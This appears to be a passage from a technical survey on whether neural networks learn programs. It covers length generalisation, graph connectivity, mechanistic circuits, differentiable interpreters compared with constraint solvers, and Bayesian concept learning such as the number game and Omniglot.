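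### When a procedure extends beyond its training data

Addition modulo 113 uses only numbers up to 112, so it can't test whether a network's learned procedure works on longer inputs. Hattie Zhou and co-authors (2023) studied this question by writing programs in RASP-L, a small language whose operations are easy for a transformer to learn. They conjectured that transformers tend to extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on short inputs. Theorists later made this idea more precise using C-RASP, the language based on counting.

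A transformer can copy a string of any length if no symbol repeats, by finding the symbol it has just written in the original and writing the one after it. If symbols repeat, this method finds several matches, and Zhou and co-authors found that transformers then failed on strings longer than those they were trained on. The way a task is written also matters. The first digit of 999 + 1 depends on a carry that starts at the last digit, but if the answer is written from the last digit to the first, each step needs only two digits and a carry. Reversing the digits and labelling their positions helped transformers add longer numbers.

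Even when a network could learn a suitable algorithm, the wrong training data can lead it to learn something else. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. Given a list of the links between points, the networks had to determine whether a path connected each pair. They almost always got every pair right on new random graphs, but almost never did so on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points each.

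The networks had enough layers for the chains. If each point has information about everything within d steps, one layer can join three such stretches and extend the range to 3d. Starting from direct links, L layers reach 3^L steps, so two layers reach nine, the length of a ten-point chain. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer can reach this far, and that it can reach no farther when its weights are not negative. In their tests, ordinary two-layer transformers had the same limit.

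Some of the random training graphs contained connected points more than nine steps apart. The path-joining procedure cannot connect these points, so the gradient pushes the network towards a cruder rule that can reduce the loss on them by predicting a connection whenever both points have many links. This rule works well on random graphs but badly on graphs with two separate clusters, where every point has many links but no path joins the clusters.

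Ye and colleagues then trained the same kind of transformer only on graphs whose longest connection was at most nine steps, and it succeeded on the two chains. Training on examples that were too easy also failed. A simplified one-layer network can reach three steps, but it failed on chains that needed three when its training graphs stopped at two. Including a small share of paths longer than the network could handle did no harm. In practice, choosing such data requires knowing both the algorithm and how many steps of it the network can carry out.

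### A rule with one entry missing

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests whether a network only interpolates, meaning that it answers new questions according to their similarity to training examples. The test uses a task in which similarity gives the wrong answer. The network must predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every time step, each cell takes the parity of its own value and its two neighbours' values. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries. Gray withheld one entry from training by ignoring the network's errors wherever that pattern occurred.

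Suppose the missing pattern is 111, whose correct output is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one bit (011, 101 and 110) all have output 0. The three that differ in two bits have output 1, and 000 has output 0. A vote that gives closer patterns at least as much weight as farther ones can therefore never favour the correct output. Gray proved similar results for several standard similarity-based methods, all of which scored 0% in the experiments.

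Later time steps still provide indirect evidence about the missing entry. The network predicts four time steps in a row, using each prediction as the input to the next. If it wrongly outputs 0 for 111, the three cells that depend on that value at the next step are wrong too, and the training loss normally includes those errors. An equation solver confirmed that two time steps contain enough information to determine the missing outputs, but one step does not.

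The two-layer transformer often recovered the missing entry, but only with long training. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. Gray then used 220 passes for the patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

The network's accuracy depended heavily on what it passed from one step to the next. Gray tested this on another rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden. When the network passed on its predicted probabilities, so that the gradient could flow back through all four steps, it got 97% of the hidden outputs right on average. It got 66% when it first rounded its predictions to 0 or 1, and 63% when it predicted only one step. Always choosing the more common hidden output gives 62.5%.

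A second test used chains of two operations on whole numbers, such as XOR followed by OR. The transformer was trained on 48 of 49 pairs of operations and had to identify the remaining pair from a numerical example, then apply it to a new number. On four pairs that Gray studied closely, accuracy was between 28% and 73%, while the best method based on similarity reached 18%. When the training data left out the intermediate results, the transformer's accuracy fell to between 6% and 33%.

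These experiments refute the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples. However, the missing entry was "never seen" only in a loose sense, because the visible data determine it completely. The network also had help from the set-up, which assumes a constant rule by applying the same network at every time step, and from a training method that let errors at later steps correct earlier ones. It made a real inference by solving for an unknown value in a fixed rule, but this is much smaller than discovering a new kind of rule.

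### Procedures inside larger networks

Chris Olah and co-authors (2020) looked for similar procedures in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They collected or generated images that strongly activate individual units to find out what those units respond to, then followed the weights between layers. They found units for curves, corners and parts of objects between the early units for edges and the late ones for whole objects. A unit that responds to cars gets strong input from units for windows, car bodies and wheels, in roughly the positions where a car has them. A unit for dog heads gets input from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

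Olah and co-authors call such groups of connected units "circuits". The same edge detectors help detect wheels, faces and buildings. This reuse fits the theory that perception is learnable because its functions consist of small parts. The evidence is less complete than for modular addition, because nobody has reduced all of InceptionV1 to a short procedure and tested that procedure on every input.

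Language models do arithmetic in a messier way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) traced how several of them answer simple problems, and found a small set of important neurons that each implement a crude rule. For instance, a neuron might respond when the first number lies in a certain range and raise the scores of a group of plausible answers. No single neuron computes the result, but their combined effect usually gives the correct answer the highest score. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". This mechanism was already the main source of correct answers early in training, so the models did not seem to go through a long phase of pure memorisation first.

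Later work found more order in these rules. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that combines circles with a straight line. They argue that the models add by rotating along it, much like the small network that adds modulo 113. The same year, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and their combined output was 95.

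These findings can be reconciled. The last digit of a number is its position on a circle with ten points, so a neuron that responds to last digits can be both one of the crude rules and part of a trigonometric procedure. The three studies mostly covered short problems that the model answers without writing out steps, so they provide little evidence about a model that works through a long sum digit by digit, and none about one that runs a calculator program.

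### Is deep learning a form of program synthesis?

Many researchers who study the insides of networks suspect that these cases reflect a general pattern, and that deep learning succeeds because it is a tractable form of program synthesis. They hypothesize that training finds simple programs that explain the data, as Solomonoff induction would, but by gradient descent instead of weighing every program. Here, a program is any computation built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs.

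Modular addition provides the clearest support for the hypothesis. The network could fit the training pairs either by memorising the answers or by using the trigonometric procedure, and it performed well on new pairs when it used the procedure. The circuits in InceptionV1 provide further evidence from a network with a practical use.

Proponents of the program synthesis hypothesis also cite indirect evidence. Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors (2017) showed that the same image network that generalises well from real labels can also memorise completely random ones, so the network's size can't explain why it generalises. Under the hypothesis, training on real labels can find a short explanation for them, but random labels have none, so the network can only memorise them. Networks with different designs also tend to develop similar internal representations, as if they were all approaching the same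 solution. However, a general preference for simple functions predicts much of this too, so these findings are not specific evidence for program synthesis.

A more direct objection is that most networks look nothing like a tidy program. Proponents answer with an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), who applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running Atari games. Those methods failed to reveal how the chip worked, even though it runs programs. The comparison shows that failing to find a program is weak evidence that none exists. But proponents could explain away any failure this way, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

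The broad definition of a program causes a similar problem. Danhofer and colleagues proved that every efficiently computable function can be built from small pieces, but so can a bag of heuristics. If almost any successful network counts as having learned a program, the hypothesis is substantial only with the added claim that the program is simple.

Gradient descent did not simply favour the shortest description in the graph-memorising transformers studied by Noroozizadeh and colleagues. The transformers stored a map of the whole graph instead of a list of its edges. By the researchers' count, a list needs about one entry per edge, while a map needs a set of coordinates for every node. The graphs have one fewer edge than nodes, so the list is at least as short as the map. The researchers found that neither limited capacity nor an obvious pressure from the training method explains why the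 transformers learned the map.

### What a program is in a space of weights, and how SGD finds it

Proponents of the hypothesis concede two large gaps. The first is that nobody has defined what a program is in a continuous space of weights. A complete lookup table for addition modulo 113 and the trigonometric procedure give the same answers for all 12,769 pairs of inputs, so the program must depend on the weights and not only on the function the network computes. But if we move the weights gradually from one solution to the other, the outputs also change gradually, and there is no natural point at which one program turns into the other.

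The other gap is how SGD finds such programs in a reasonable amount of time. Known methods that approximate Solomonoff induction by explicit search take exponential time, whereas SGD follows only the local slope. Perhaps programs with shared parts lie close together in weight space, with simple programs on the way to more complex ones, so that training could build a program piece by piece. SGD learns the staircase targets studied by Abbe and colleagues in this way, but it struggles with large random parities, which have no easier pieces to learn first.

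Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe developed, may help with the first gap. It studies degenerate settings of the weights, where some small changes to the weights do not affect the output for any input, at least to a first approximation. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights make no difference, and the network behaves like a smaller one. Part of a program could therefore appear or disappear even though the weights change smoothly.

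Degenerate solutions also occupy more of the weight space. For example, if a network with two weights, a and b, outputs abx and the correct output is always zero, the squared error is proportional to a²b², which is tiny whenever either weight is close to zero. If we draw both weights uniformly between −1 and 1, a²b² falls below 0.0001 about 5.6% of the time. For an ordinary bowl-shaped error, a² + b², the figure is only 0.008%. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the weights would therefore favour degenerate solutions before seeing any data.

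In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry debate an earlier version of the program synthesis hypothesis that is based on this argument. Like the researchers who studied networks with random weights, Lucius holds that simple functions take up far more of the weight space than complex ones, and infers that fitting a large network to data is a crude approximation to Solomonoff induction. Dmitry objects that what SGD can find matters more than how much space a solution occupies. SGD can learn a good solution only if a series of small improvements leads to it from a typical starting point.

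Dmitry's main example is parity. SGD cannot find the most compact solution, and a network that does solve parity, for example because it has learned language and logic, does so less directly. Lucius accepts the point and says the argument from volume is deliberately simplified. The objection also limits what singular learning theory can explain, because its main results are about Bayesian learning, not SGD.

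### A dispute over the name

Researchers trained in program synthesis object that proponents of the hypothesis use the term to mean nearly the opposite of what it means in their field. There, synthesis often means searching a restricted set of candidates for an explicit program, and one of the first methods students learn is to try every program in order. Proponents chose the word because gradient descent seems to construct a solution gradually and cannot be listing and testing candidates. The critics suggest "program induction", an existing term for learning programs from data.

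One proponent replies that the word "induction" suggests predicting sequences and fits reinforcement learning poorly. He also rejects the complaint that the hypothesis merely restates the fact that programs are functions. Because programs are functions, finding a program is a special case of fitting a function. The hypothesis is the reverse claim that an apparently general way of fitting functions behaves like a search for simple programs. Fitting a polynomial doesn't behave like this, because it is limited in advance to a narrow class of functions.

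Once the terms are clear, some critics find the hypothesis that networks build solutions from reusable parts unsurprising, and ask what else a network could be doing. They expect the result to resemble an evolved organism, with many separate parts but also many tangled connections. That is a fair description of how language models do arithmetic. It is also a reason to keep the usual meaning of program synthesis, which is producing an explicit program that a person can read, check against a specification and run on longer inputs. Recovering such a program from even a small network that adds two numbers took a research project.

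## Gradient descent against search in finding programs from examples

With a differentiable interpreter, gradient descent searches over source code, so nobody has to decode the program from a network's weights. Other search methods can attempt the same problem and can therefore be compared directly with gradient descent.

### How a differentiable interpreter works

Suppose a one-line program applies an unknown instruction to two bits. The candidates are AND, OR, XOR (which outputs 1 when the bits differ), and NOT and COPY, which use only the first bit. The program is specified by two examples, in which inputs 1 and 0 should give 1, and inputs 1 and 1 should give 0. Only XOR fits both examples.

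The interpreter starts with a probability for each of the five instructions, say 0.2. It runs them all and weights each result by the probability of its instruction. For inputs 1 and 0, three of the five instructions output 1, so the mixture gives the right answer with probability 0.6. For inputs 1 and 1, two instructions output 0, so the probability of the right answer is 0.4. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, 0.51 + 0.92 = 1.43. It is zero only when both right outputs have probability 1.

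Each probability comes from an adjustable score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that the probabilities always sum to one. The first gradient step changes the scores in these proportions:

| Instruction | Output for 1, 0 (should be 1) | Output for 1, 1 (should be 0) | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0 | 1 | −0.40 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −0.07 |
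| XOR | 1 | 0 | +0.43 |
| NOT | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| COPY | 1 | 1 | −0.07 |

Further steps concentrate the probability on XOR.

Longer programs have more unknowns, such as which registers an instruction reads and which line runs next. The interpreter treats them all in the same way. At an "if", it runs both branches and averages the results, weighted by the probability of the condition. When an instruction f combines two uncertain values a and b, the probability of the output y is

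P(y) = Σ P(a) × P(b), summed over every pair for which f(a, b) = y.

This formula assumes that a and b are independent, which is often false. If a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the XOR of that bit with itself must be 0, but the formula gives 0 a probability of only one half. Tracking every dependence would amount to enumerating the programs, so the formula ignores dependence to keep the calculation fast. Because of this approximation, the loss at a point between two programs can be a poor guide to either of them.

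### Twelve tasks and four solvers

Gaunt and colleagues compared this method with three others. An integer linear programming solver treats the problem as linear constraints on variables that must be 0 or 1. Z3, a general constraint solver, takes the problem as a logical formula. Sketch, a program synthesis system, treats the interpreter as a partial program and fills in the missing source code. All four solvers worked from the same description of the interpreter and the same 5 to 16 examples per task.

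The twelve tasks used four kinds of machine: Turing machines, logic circuits, and two small languages with memory and branching, called Basic Block and Assembly. The other solvers had one run of up to four hours per task. Gradient descent had 20 random starts with default settings, followed on most tasks by 2,400 more runs, with 20 starts for each of 120 combinations of settings. The table gives seven of the tasks:

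| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent, success rate with best settings | Integer programming | Z3 | Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invert the bits on a tape | 10⁴ | 100% | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Subtract one from a binary number | 10⁹ | 25% | 192 s | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Full adder circuit | 10¹³ | 0% | 38 s | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Two-bit adder circuit | 10²² | 0% | 13,077 s | 174 s | 355 s |
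| Read an array element (Assembly) | 10¹³ | 90% | 3.6 s | 10.5 s | 3.8 s |
| Subtract one from each array element (Basic Block) | 10¹⁹ | 5% | none in 4 hours | none in 4 hours | 559 s |
| Read a linked-list element (Basic Block) | 10³³ | 0% | none in 4 hours | none in 4 hours | 5,493 s |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, Z3 and integer programming solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six at least once. Gradient descent found a program for the Basic Block array task, where two of the other methods ran out of time, but it succeeded only once in 2,400 runs, which would take roughly 45 days if run one after another.

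Gradient descent failed most strikingly on the full adder, a circuit that adds two bits and a carry, and outputs a sum bit and a new carry. The eight examples cover every possible input, and five gates are enough. Z3 found a circuit in 1.9 seconds. Gradient descent found none in 2,400 runs, each of which took at least 35 times as long as Z3. When Gaunt and colleagues allowed five times as many training steps, three of 2,400 runs succeeded.

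The full adder is not a hard function for gradient descent to learn. Its sum bit is the parity of three bits, and Barak and colleagues' small networks learned three-bit parities even when the relevant bits were hidden among many others. An ordinary network can fit such a function by combining the outputs of many units, none of which has to be a logic gate. The differentiable interpreter must find specific gates and wires that are all correct together. The full adder is therefore good evidence about searching for source code but not about learning functions.

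Explicit search also depends on how the problem is written. The Basic Block and Assembly languages can express the same programs, but Assembly favours sequences of instructions with few branches. Sketch solved the linked-list task in 17 seconds in Assembly, over 300 times faster than in Basic Block.

### Where the gradient vanishes

To study one cause of failure in isolation, Gaunt and colleagues built a problem called the parity chain. It consists of K bits arranged in a ring. The solver knows that the first bit is 0 and that every pair of neighbours has even parity, which means that the two bits are equal. All the bits must therefore be 0, as anyone can find by going once around the ring. The percentages are the shares of gradient descent runs that found this answer:

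| Bits in the ring | Default settings | Best of 100 settings | Average over all settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 8 | 53% | 100% | 42% |
| 16 | 14% | 100% | 21% |
| 32 | 0% | 70% | 4% |
| 64 | 0% | 80% | 1% |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gaunt and colleagues call the 80% an anomaly because, with those settings, the random start made very little difference and the successful runs were nearly identical.

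The statistical query (SQ) argument does not explain this failure, because each observation involves only two bits. The trouble is that different stretches of the ring can settle on different values. Suppose one stretch has settled on 0 and the next on 1, with a single undecided bit between them. Let b be the probability that the undecided bit is 1. It equals its left neighbour, which is 0, with probability 1 − b, and its right neighbour, which is 1, with probability b. Its part of the loss is

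−ln(1 − b) − ln(b),

and the slope of this is 1/(1 − b) − 1/b. At b = 0.5 the slope is 2 − 2 = 0. The two neighbours pull equally hard in opposite directions.

The undecided bit doesn't move its neighbours either. If a is the probability that the left neighbour is 1, it matches a bit at 0.5 with probability 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a), which is 0.5 for any a. The next bit to the left, which is also 0, keeps the left neighbour at 0. The same applies on the right. Every gradient is therefore zero, although the loss around the undecided bit is 1.39 and would be zero at the correct answer.

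The boundary could move one place to the right if the undecided bit became 0 and its right neighbour became undecided. The loss is 1.39 before and after this move, but it rises to 1.56 halfway through, when the two bits are at 0.25 and 0.75. Gradient descent does not cross this barrier, but random noise added to the gradients can push a boundary over it, which probably explains why noise helps on short chains. Boundaries then move at random until two of them meet and cancel, which takes longer on a larger ring. Gaunt and colleagues proved that the number of arrangements with zero gradient grows at least as fast as 2^((K−1)/2), which is more than 10¹⁹ for 128 bits.

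### Spare gates and wires

Large networks seem to avoid many such traps because they have far more weights than they need, and Gaunt and colleagues tested whether extra gates and wires would help an interpreter in the same way. Their small test case was NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The smallest solution has two gates (AND, then NOT) and two wires. Training succeeded from 36% of 100 random starts with exactly these parts, and from 60% with a third gate and a third wire. The extra parts raised the adjustable quantities from 14 to 30 and gave the problem several correct solutions instead of one. Training also paused more often at places that looked like saddle points, from which it could escape.

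Spare gates and wires also raised gradient descent's success rate on the full adder. Its expected time to find a solution did not clearly increase with the size of the circuit, whereas larger circuits generally slowed the constraint solvers. This is an advantage when nobody knows in advance how large the program must be. The benchmark therefore used the conditions that suit gradient descent least, because it gave every solver the smallest workable machine. Even with this advantage, gradient descent was not competitive with the constraint solvers on these tasks.

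### Using a network to guide the search

The twelve-task comparison tested only how well each method searches from scratch, without using anything learned from finding one program to help find the next. Gaunt and colleagues remained optimistic about using machine learning to guide conventional search, and three of them worked on DeepCoder, which Matej Balog and co-authors introduced the same year.

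DeepCoder writes short programs that transform lists of whole numbers. For example, one program sorts a list, adds 1 to each number, keeps the numbers above 3 and sums them. Given [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], it produces [1, 1, 3, 4, 5], then [2, 2, 4, 5, 6], then [4, 5, 6], and finally 15. To make training data, the researchers generated many programs and ran them on sample inputs. They then trained a network to predict each program's components from its inputs and outputs. If every output list is in order, for instance, sorting is a likely component.

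Predicting which components a program uses is much easier for gradient descent than finding the whole program. The network can learn to recognise signs of sorting without having to identify the program's other operations, and training scores its prediction for each component separately. A conventional search then assembles the components. One version starts with only the most probable components and adds the next most probable whenever it fails to find a program that fits the examples.

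With 15 operations, there are 759,375 sequences of five. If the network correctly picks out five likely operations, only 3,125 sequences remain, 243 times fewer. Balog and co-authors reported speed-ups of about an order of magnitude over the same search methods without the network. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with program length, though more slowly. Five operations still give nearly ten million sequences of ten. Language models that write code extend the idea by proposing whole programs instead of a list of likely parts.

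### Constants are easier than structure

A program such as 2 sin(3x) has a structure, the arrangement of its operations, and constants, 2 and 3. A small change to a constant usually changes the output slightly, but there is nothing halfway between a sine and a logarithm. In *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere*, Sheneman (2026) tested searches for both structure and constants using a new differentiable interpreter for Scheme, a small general-purpose programming language. The interpreter is itself a Scheme program, which a compiler turns into differentiable operations. This provides gradients for the constants of any program it runs, including recursive programs, without further work.

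In the first test, gradient descent recovered the constants of six small programs in all 60 runs. An evolution strategy, which keeps the best of many random variations, succeeded in 27. This test was easy because each run started from randomly perturbed versions of the correct values and used data without noise. A harder test was to fit a model of El Niño, with between 58 and 611 adjustable numbers, to real sea temperatures. Two gradient methods converged on stable models at every size, while a gradient-free method minimising the same loss failed even with 58 adjustable numbers.

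Searching for structure gave the opposite result. Sheneman used twelve targets of the form a × op₁(x, op₂(x)), with eight choices for each operation and therefore 64 pairs. Gradient descent worked on a mixture of operations that gradually sharpened into a single choice. Each method had 20 attempts per target:

| Method | Correct pair found | Time per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try all 64 pairs | 100% | 0.012 s |
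| Evolutionary search | 82.9% | 0.57 s |
| Gradient descent | 10.8% | 689 s |
| One random pair | 2.1% | not given |

A success rate of 10.8% is about what trying seven of the 64 pairs at random would give. Gradient descent also had extra information, because its loss compared the function's slope as well as its value. When it found the right operations, its constants were about twice as accurate as those from exhaustive search. Sheneman leaves open whether gradients would be more competitive when there are too many structures to try exhaustively.

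Gradient descent can fail to find the value of a constant even when the formula has the right structure. In another experiment, the language model GPT-5.5 proposed the correct formula for a decaying curve plus a sine wave. The wave's frequency was about 3, but a single run of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, could not find it from a starting value near 1. As the frequency changes, the sine wave moves in and out of alignment with the data, so the loss has many local minima. Running a different gradient method from several starting points solved the problem in all three trials.

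Sheneman therefore combined the two kinds of search, using a language model to propose structures and gradient descent to fit their constants. The system was tested on real data from 117 lithium-ion batteries, where it predicted how capacity would fall late in a battery's life. Given only an early part of each battery's record, its error was 0.034, against 0.057 for the best hand-written model. With a longer record, the two tied. Replacing gradient descent with a gradient-free method made the errors 9 to 27 times larger for the same structures and computing time.

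On influenza data, one structure looked better than the standard model until Sheneman fitted the constants more thoroughly. The search had favoured structures that scored well after a short, incomplete fit. This is a risk whenever one search ranks its candidates by the unfinished results of another.

### A language designed by training

In all these experiments, a person chose the instructions. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns its own instructions, the Neural Language Interpreter. It has two networks. One takes input-output examples and produces a program, which is a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 512 whose meanings are arbitrary at the start. The other executes the program one token at a time, using the same weights at every step. Gradient descent trains both networks together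 on many tasks, without any human-written programs, and the tokens acquire meanings that help the networks predict outputs.

Given a new task, the trained system's first network makes an initial guess at the program. Gradient descent then adjusts the program while keeping the interpreter's weights fixed. It starts from 1,024 or 8,192 random variations of the guess and takes 100 steps from each.

Three tests used sequences of 20 symbols and asked for programs of a kind absent from training. In one, the system trained on shifting a sequence by 1 to 5 places and had to shift it by 6 to 10. In another, it trained on shifts of 7 to 9 and had to shift by 1 to 3. The last test required combinations of operations, such as reversing and shifting, that the system had practised only one at a time. Accuracy on the new tasks was:

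| Method | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Combined operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer given the examples as input | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Earlier system with one continuous code per program, refined by gradient | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, first guess | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| The same, choosing among sampled guesses | 10% | 0% | 23% |
| The same, refined by gradient | 99% | 100% | 91% |

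All these methods were almost perfect on new examples of the tasks they had trained on. In the longer-shift test, the learned programs were partly readable. Token 231 moved the sequence by one place and token 476 moved it by two. For a shift of eight, which was not in the training data, gradient search found a program with four copies of token 231 and two of token 476.

Removing the step-by-step execution or the discrete tokens reduced accuracy on new tasks from 97% to between 1% and 5%. During training, the system's choices gradually change from mixtures of tokens to nearly definite ones. When this change took only 1,000 training steps, the system failed even on familiar shifts, but with 10,000 steps it handled them with perfect accuracy.

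Macfarlane and colleagues also used the list-processing language from DeepCoder, where the system was competitive with methods trained on the correct programs. It did well on longer programs and new combinations, but the earlier system with continuous codes did better when familiar kinds of operations appeared in a new order.

### What the newer results change

The 2026 results narrow the conclusion of Gaunt and colleagues but do not overturn it. Gradient descent is still a poor way to choose among a small set of discrete instructions fixed by a person, as Sheneman found with only 64 combinations. However, Macfarlane and colleagues provide good evidence that gradient descent can find new programs when the language has been trained for that purpose. This is probably because the interpreter was trained while running mixtures of tokens, so the mixtures became useful guides to nearby programs.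 A vocabulary much larger than the tasks require may also help, as spare gates helped with circuits.

Macfarlane and colleagues did not compare gradient search with a constraint solver or exhaustive search in the learned language. For combined operations, their method took up to 819,200 gradient steps per task. If each operation needs one token, trying every pair of tokens would take only 262,144 runs of the interpreter. Exhaustive search would become impractical for longer programs, and gradient search might then be worthwhile. The learned language is also more limited than the ones that Sketch handled in 2016. It has no conditional branches, and an instruction can't take a number as an argument, so "shift by k" has to be a chain of fixed shifts.

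## Experiments on probabilistic inference in neural networks

The solvers that Gaunt and colleagues compared stop as soon as they find one program that fits the examples. Often many programs fit, and anyone who has to act on the answer needs to know how probable each one is. Estimating these probabilities is one of at least three abilities that people call "probabilistic" reasoning, which neural networks have a reputation for being bad at.

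Probabilistic inference can mean stating calibrated probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. It can also mean computing a posterior over structured hypotheses, such as rules or programs. Or it can mean using randomness inside an algorithm, as a poker player does when bluffing at random one time in ten.

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does no inference. An exact posterior gives badly calibrated predictions if the prior is wrong. A pair of dice produces random outcomes but can't do inference or make calibrated predictions.

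### The number game

*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (Joshua Tenenbaum, 1999) describes a small task that requires a posterior over rules. A hidden program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100. The player sees a few of the accepted numbers, chosen at random, and judges which others the program would accept.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people think of powers of two, although "even numbers" also fits all four. Powers of two has the higher likelihood because it covers only six numbers from 2 to 64, while there are 50 even numbers up to 100. The chance of drawing these four examples is (1/50)⁴ if the program accepts all even numbers and (1/6)⁴ if it accepts powers of two. The ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. Tenenbaum calls this advantage of the smaller set the size principle. The ratio is only 8.3 after the first example, and each further example multiplies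 it by 8.3.

The table applies this calculation to seven rules with equal prior probabilities, a much smaller set than Tenenbaum used:

| Rule | Members | Posterior after 16 | Posterior after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powers of four | 3 | 40% | 0 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 20% | 99.98% |
| Squares | 10 | 12% | 0 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 10 | 12% | 0 |
| Multiples of eight | 12 | 10% | 0 |
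| Multiples of four | 25 | 5% | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 2% | 0.02% |

A Bayesian judges a new number by adding up the posteriors of all the rules that include it. After 16 alone, 8 has a probability of 37% and 6 has a probability of 14%, so the judgments are graded. After all four examples, 32 is almost certain and 10 is almost excluded.

Likelihood alone would favor some implausible rules. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" has only four members, so it makes the four examples about five times as probable as "powers of two" does. A player rejects it only because its prior probability is very low. The task therefore requires a sensible prior over many rules, a count of the numbers each rule includes, and an average over the rules that remain.

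Tenenbaum's model had 5,083 hypotheses, nearly all intervals such as "16 to 23". He compared it with the judgments of eight people. The full model accounted for 91% of the variance in their ratings, compared with 74% for a version that ignored the size principle and 47% for one that always chose the smallest fitting rule. The version without the size principle did well after one example but stayed too vague after four, and the smallest-rule version was far too cautious after one.

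In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the game to o1-mini, an OpenAI language model from 2024, with 255 sets of examples. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), its answers were 0.56 away from those of a Bayesian model, compared with 0.36 for people. After four examples, the language model came about as close as people did. After one example, it accepted almost nothing except the example itself, and the version of the Bayesian model that always picks the single most likely rule described it best.

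The answer format may explain part of this apparent failure to average over rules. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" for each number. If the probability that 8 fits the rule is 37%, a model that gives the likelier answer will answer "no" in all ten repetitions, even if its inference is perfect. People also answered yes or no, but the researchers averaged over at least nine people, whose guesses differed. The other models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, showed less systematic patterns than o1-mini. These results may not carry over to the models of late 2026.

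Human answers aren't perfectly Bayesian either. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) starts from a network trained to imitate Tenenbaum's model and uses it to look for patterns in people's answers that the Bayesian model misses.

### Learning a character from one example

The number game is easy for a computer because someone has already listed the rules. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) studied a task where the hypotheses are programs that nobody can list. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main test, a person or a machine sees one example of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else.

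Their method, Bayesian program learning, treats a character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the strokes, the parts of each stroke and how the strokes connect, for instance that the second stroke begins somewhere along the first. A higher-level program generates these programs at random and serves as the prior. The researchers fitted its parameters to 30 of the alphabets. Given a new character, the method searches for the drawing programs most likely to have produced the image, then estimates how probable each candidate image is under those programs.

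In a 2015 lecture, Tenenbaum showed a distorted character that scored −758 under the right program and −1,880 under a wrong one. These scores are log probabilities, so even in base 2, the image is more than 10³³⁰ times as probable under the right program. Such ratios can rank the candidate programs, but they are not evidence that the probabilities are well calibrated.

The error rates in the main test were:

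| Method | Errors |
| --- | --- |
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network, trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |

The method could also draw new examples of a character from a single image. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right only about half the time.

The comparison favours Bayesian program learning in one respect. The researchers built in the idea of strokes and relations and fitted the prior to recordings of how people moved the pen, while the convolutional networks had only the images. Tenenbaum said that the general notion of objects and parts was not learned. He also warned his audience never to bet against deep learning.

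In a 2019 review of later work, Lake and his co-authors reported a network with an error rate of 1.5%, lower than people's. It had trained on additional alphabets and artificially altered images. With the original training set, the best network in the review had an error rate of 7.3%. So gradient descent can reach human accuracy on this classification task, but it needed more data, and the drawing programs could also do tasks other than classification.

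### Training a network to give the Bayesian answer

Bayesian program learning runs a new search for every character. Amortised inference moves that work into training. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced a simple version called the prior-data fitted network. Its training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task at random from the prior, for example a random smooth curve.
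2. Draw a small dataset from that task and hide some of the labels.
3. Give the network the rest of the dataset and have it predict a probability distribution for each hidden label.
4. Take a gradient step that raises the probability of the true labels.

After training, the user supplies a real dataset in place of the simulated one, and the network predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its weights.

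An example with coins shows why this yields Bayesian predictions. Suppose half of all coins are fair and half have two heads. Among 1,000 simulated coins, all 500 two-headed coins and about 250 of the fair ones land heads on the first toss. About 625 of those 750 land heads again on the second toss. After one head, the network has received the same input in all 750 cases, so its average loss is lowest if it predicts heads with probability 625/750, or about 83%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The posterior probability that the coin has two heads is 2/3, so the next toss is heads with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

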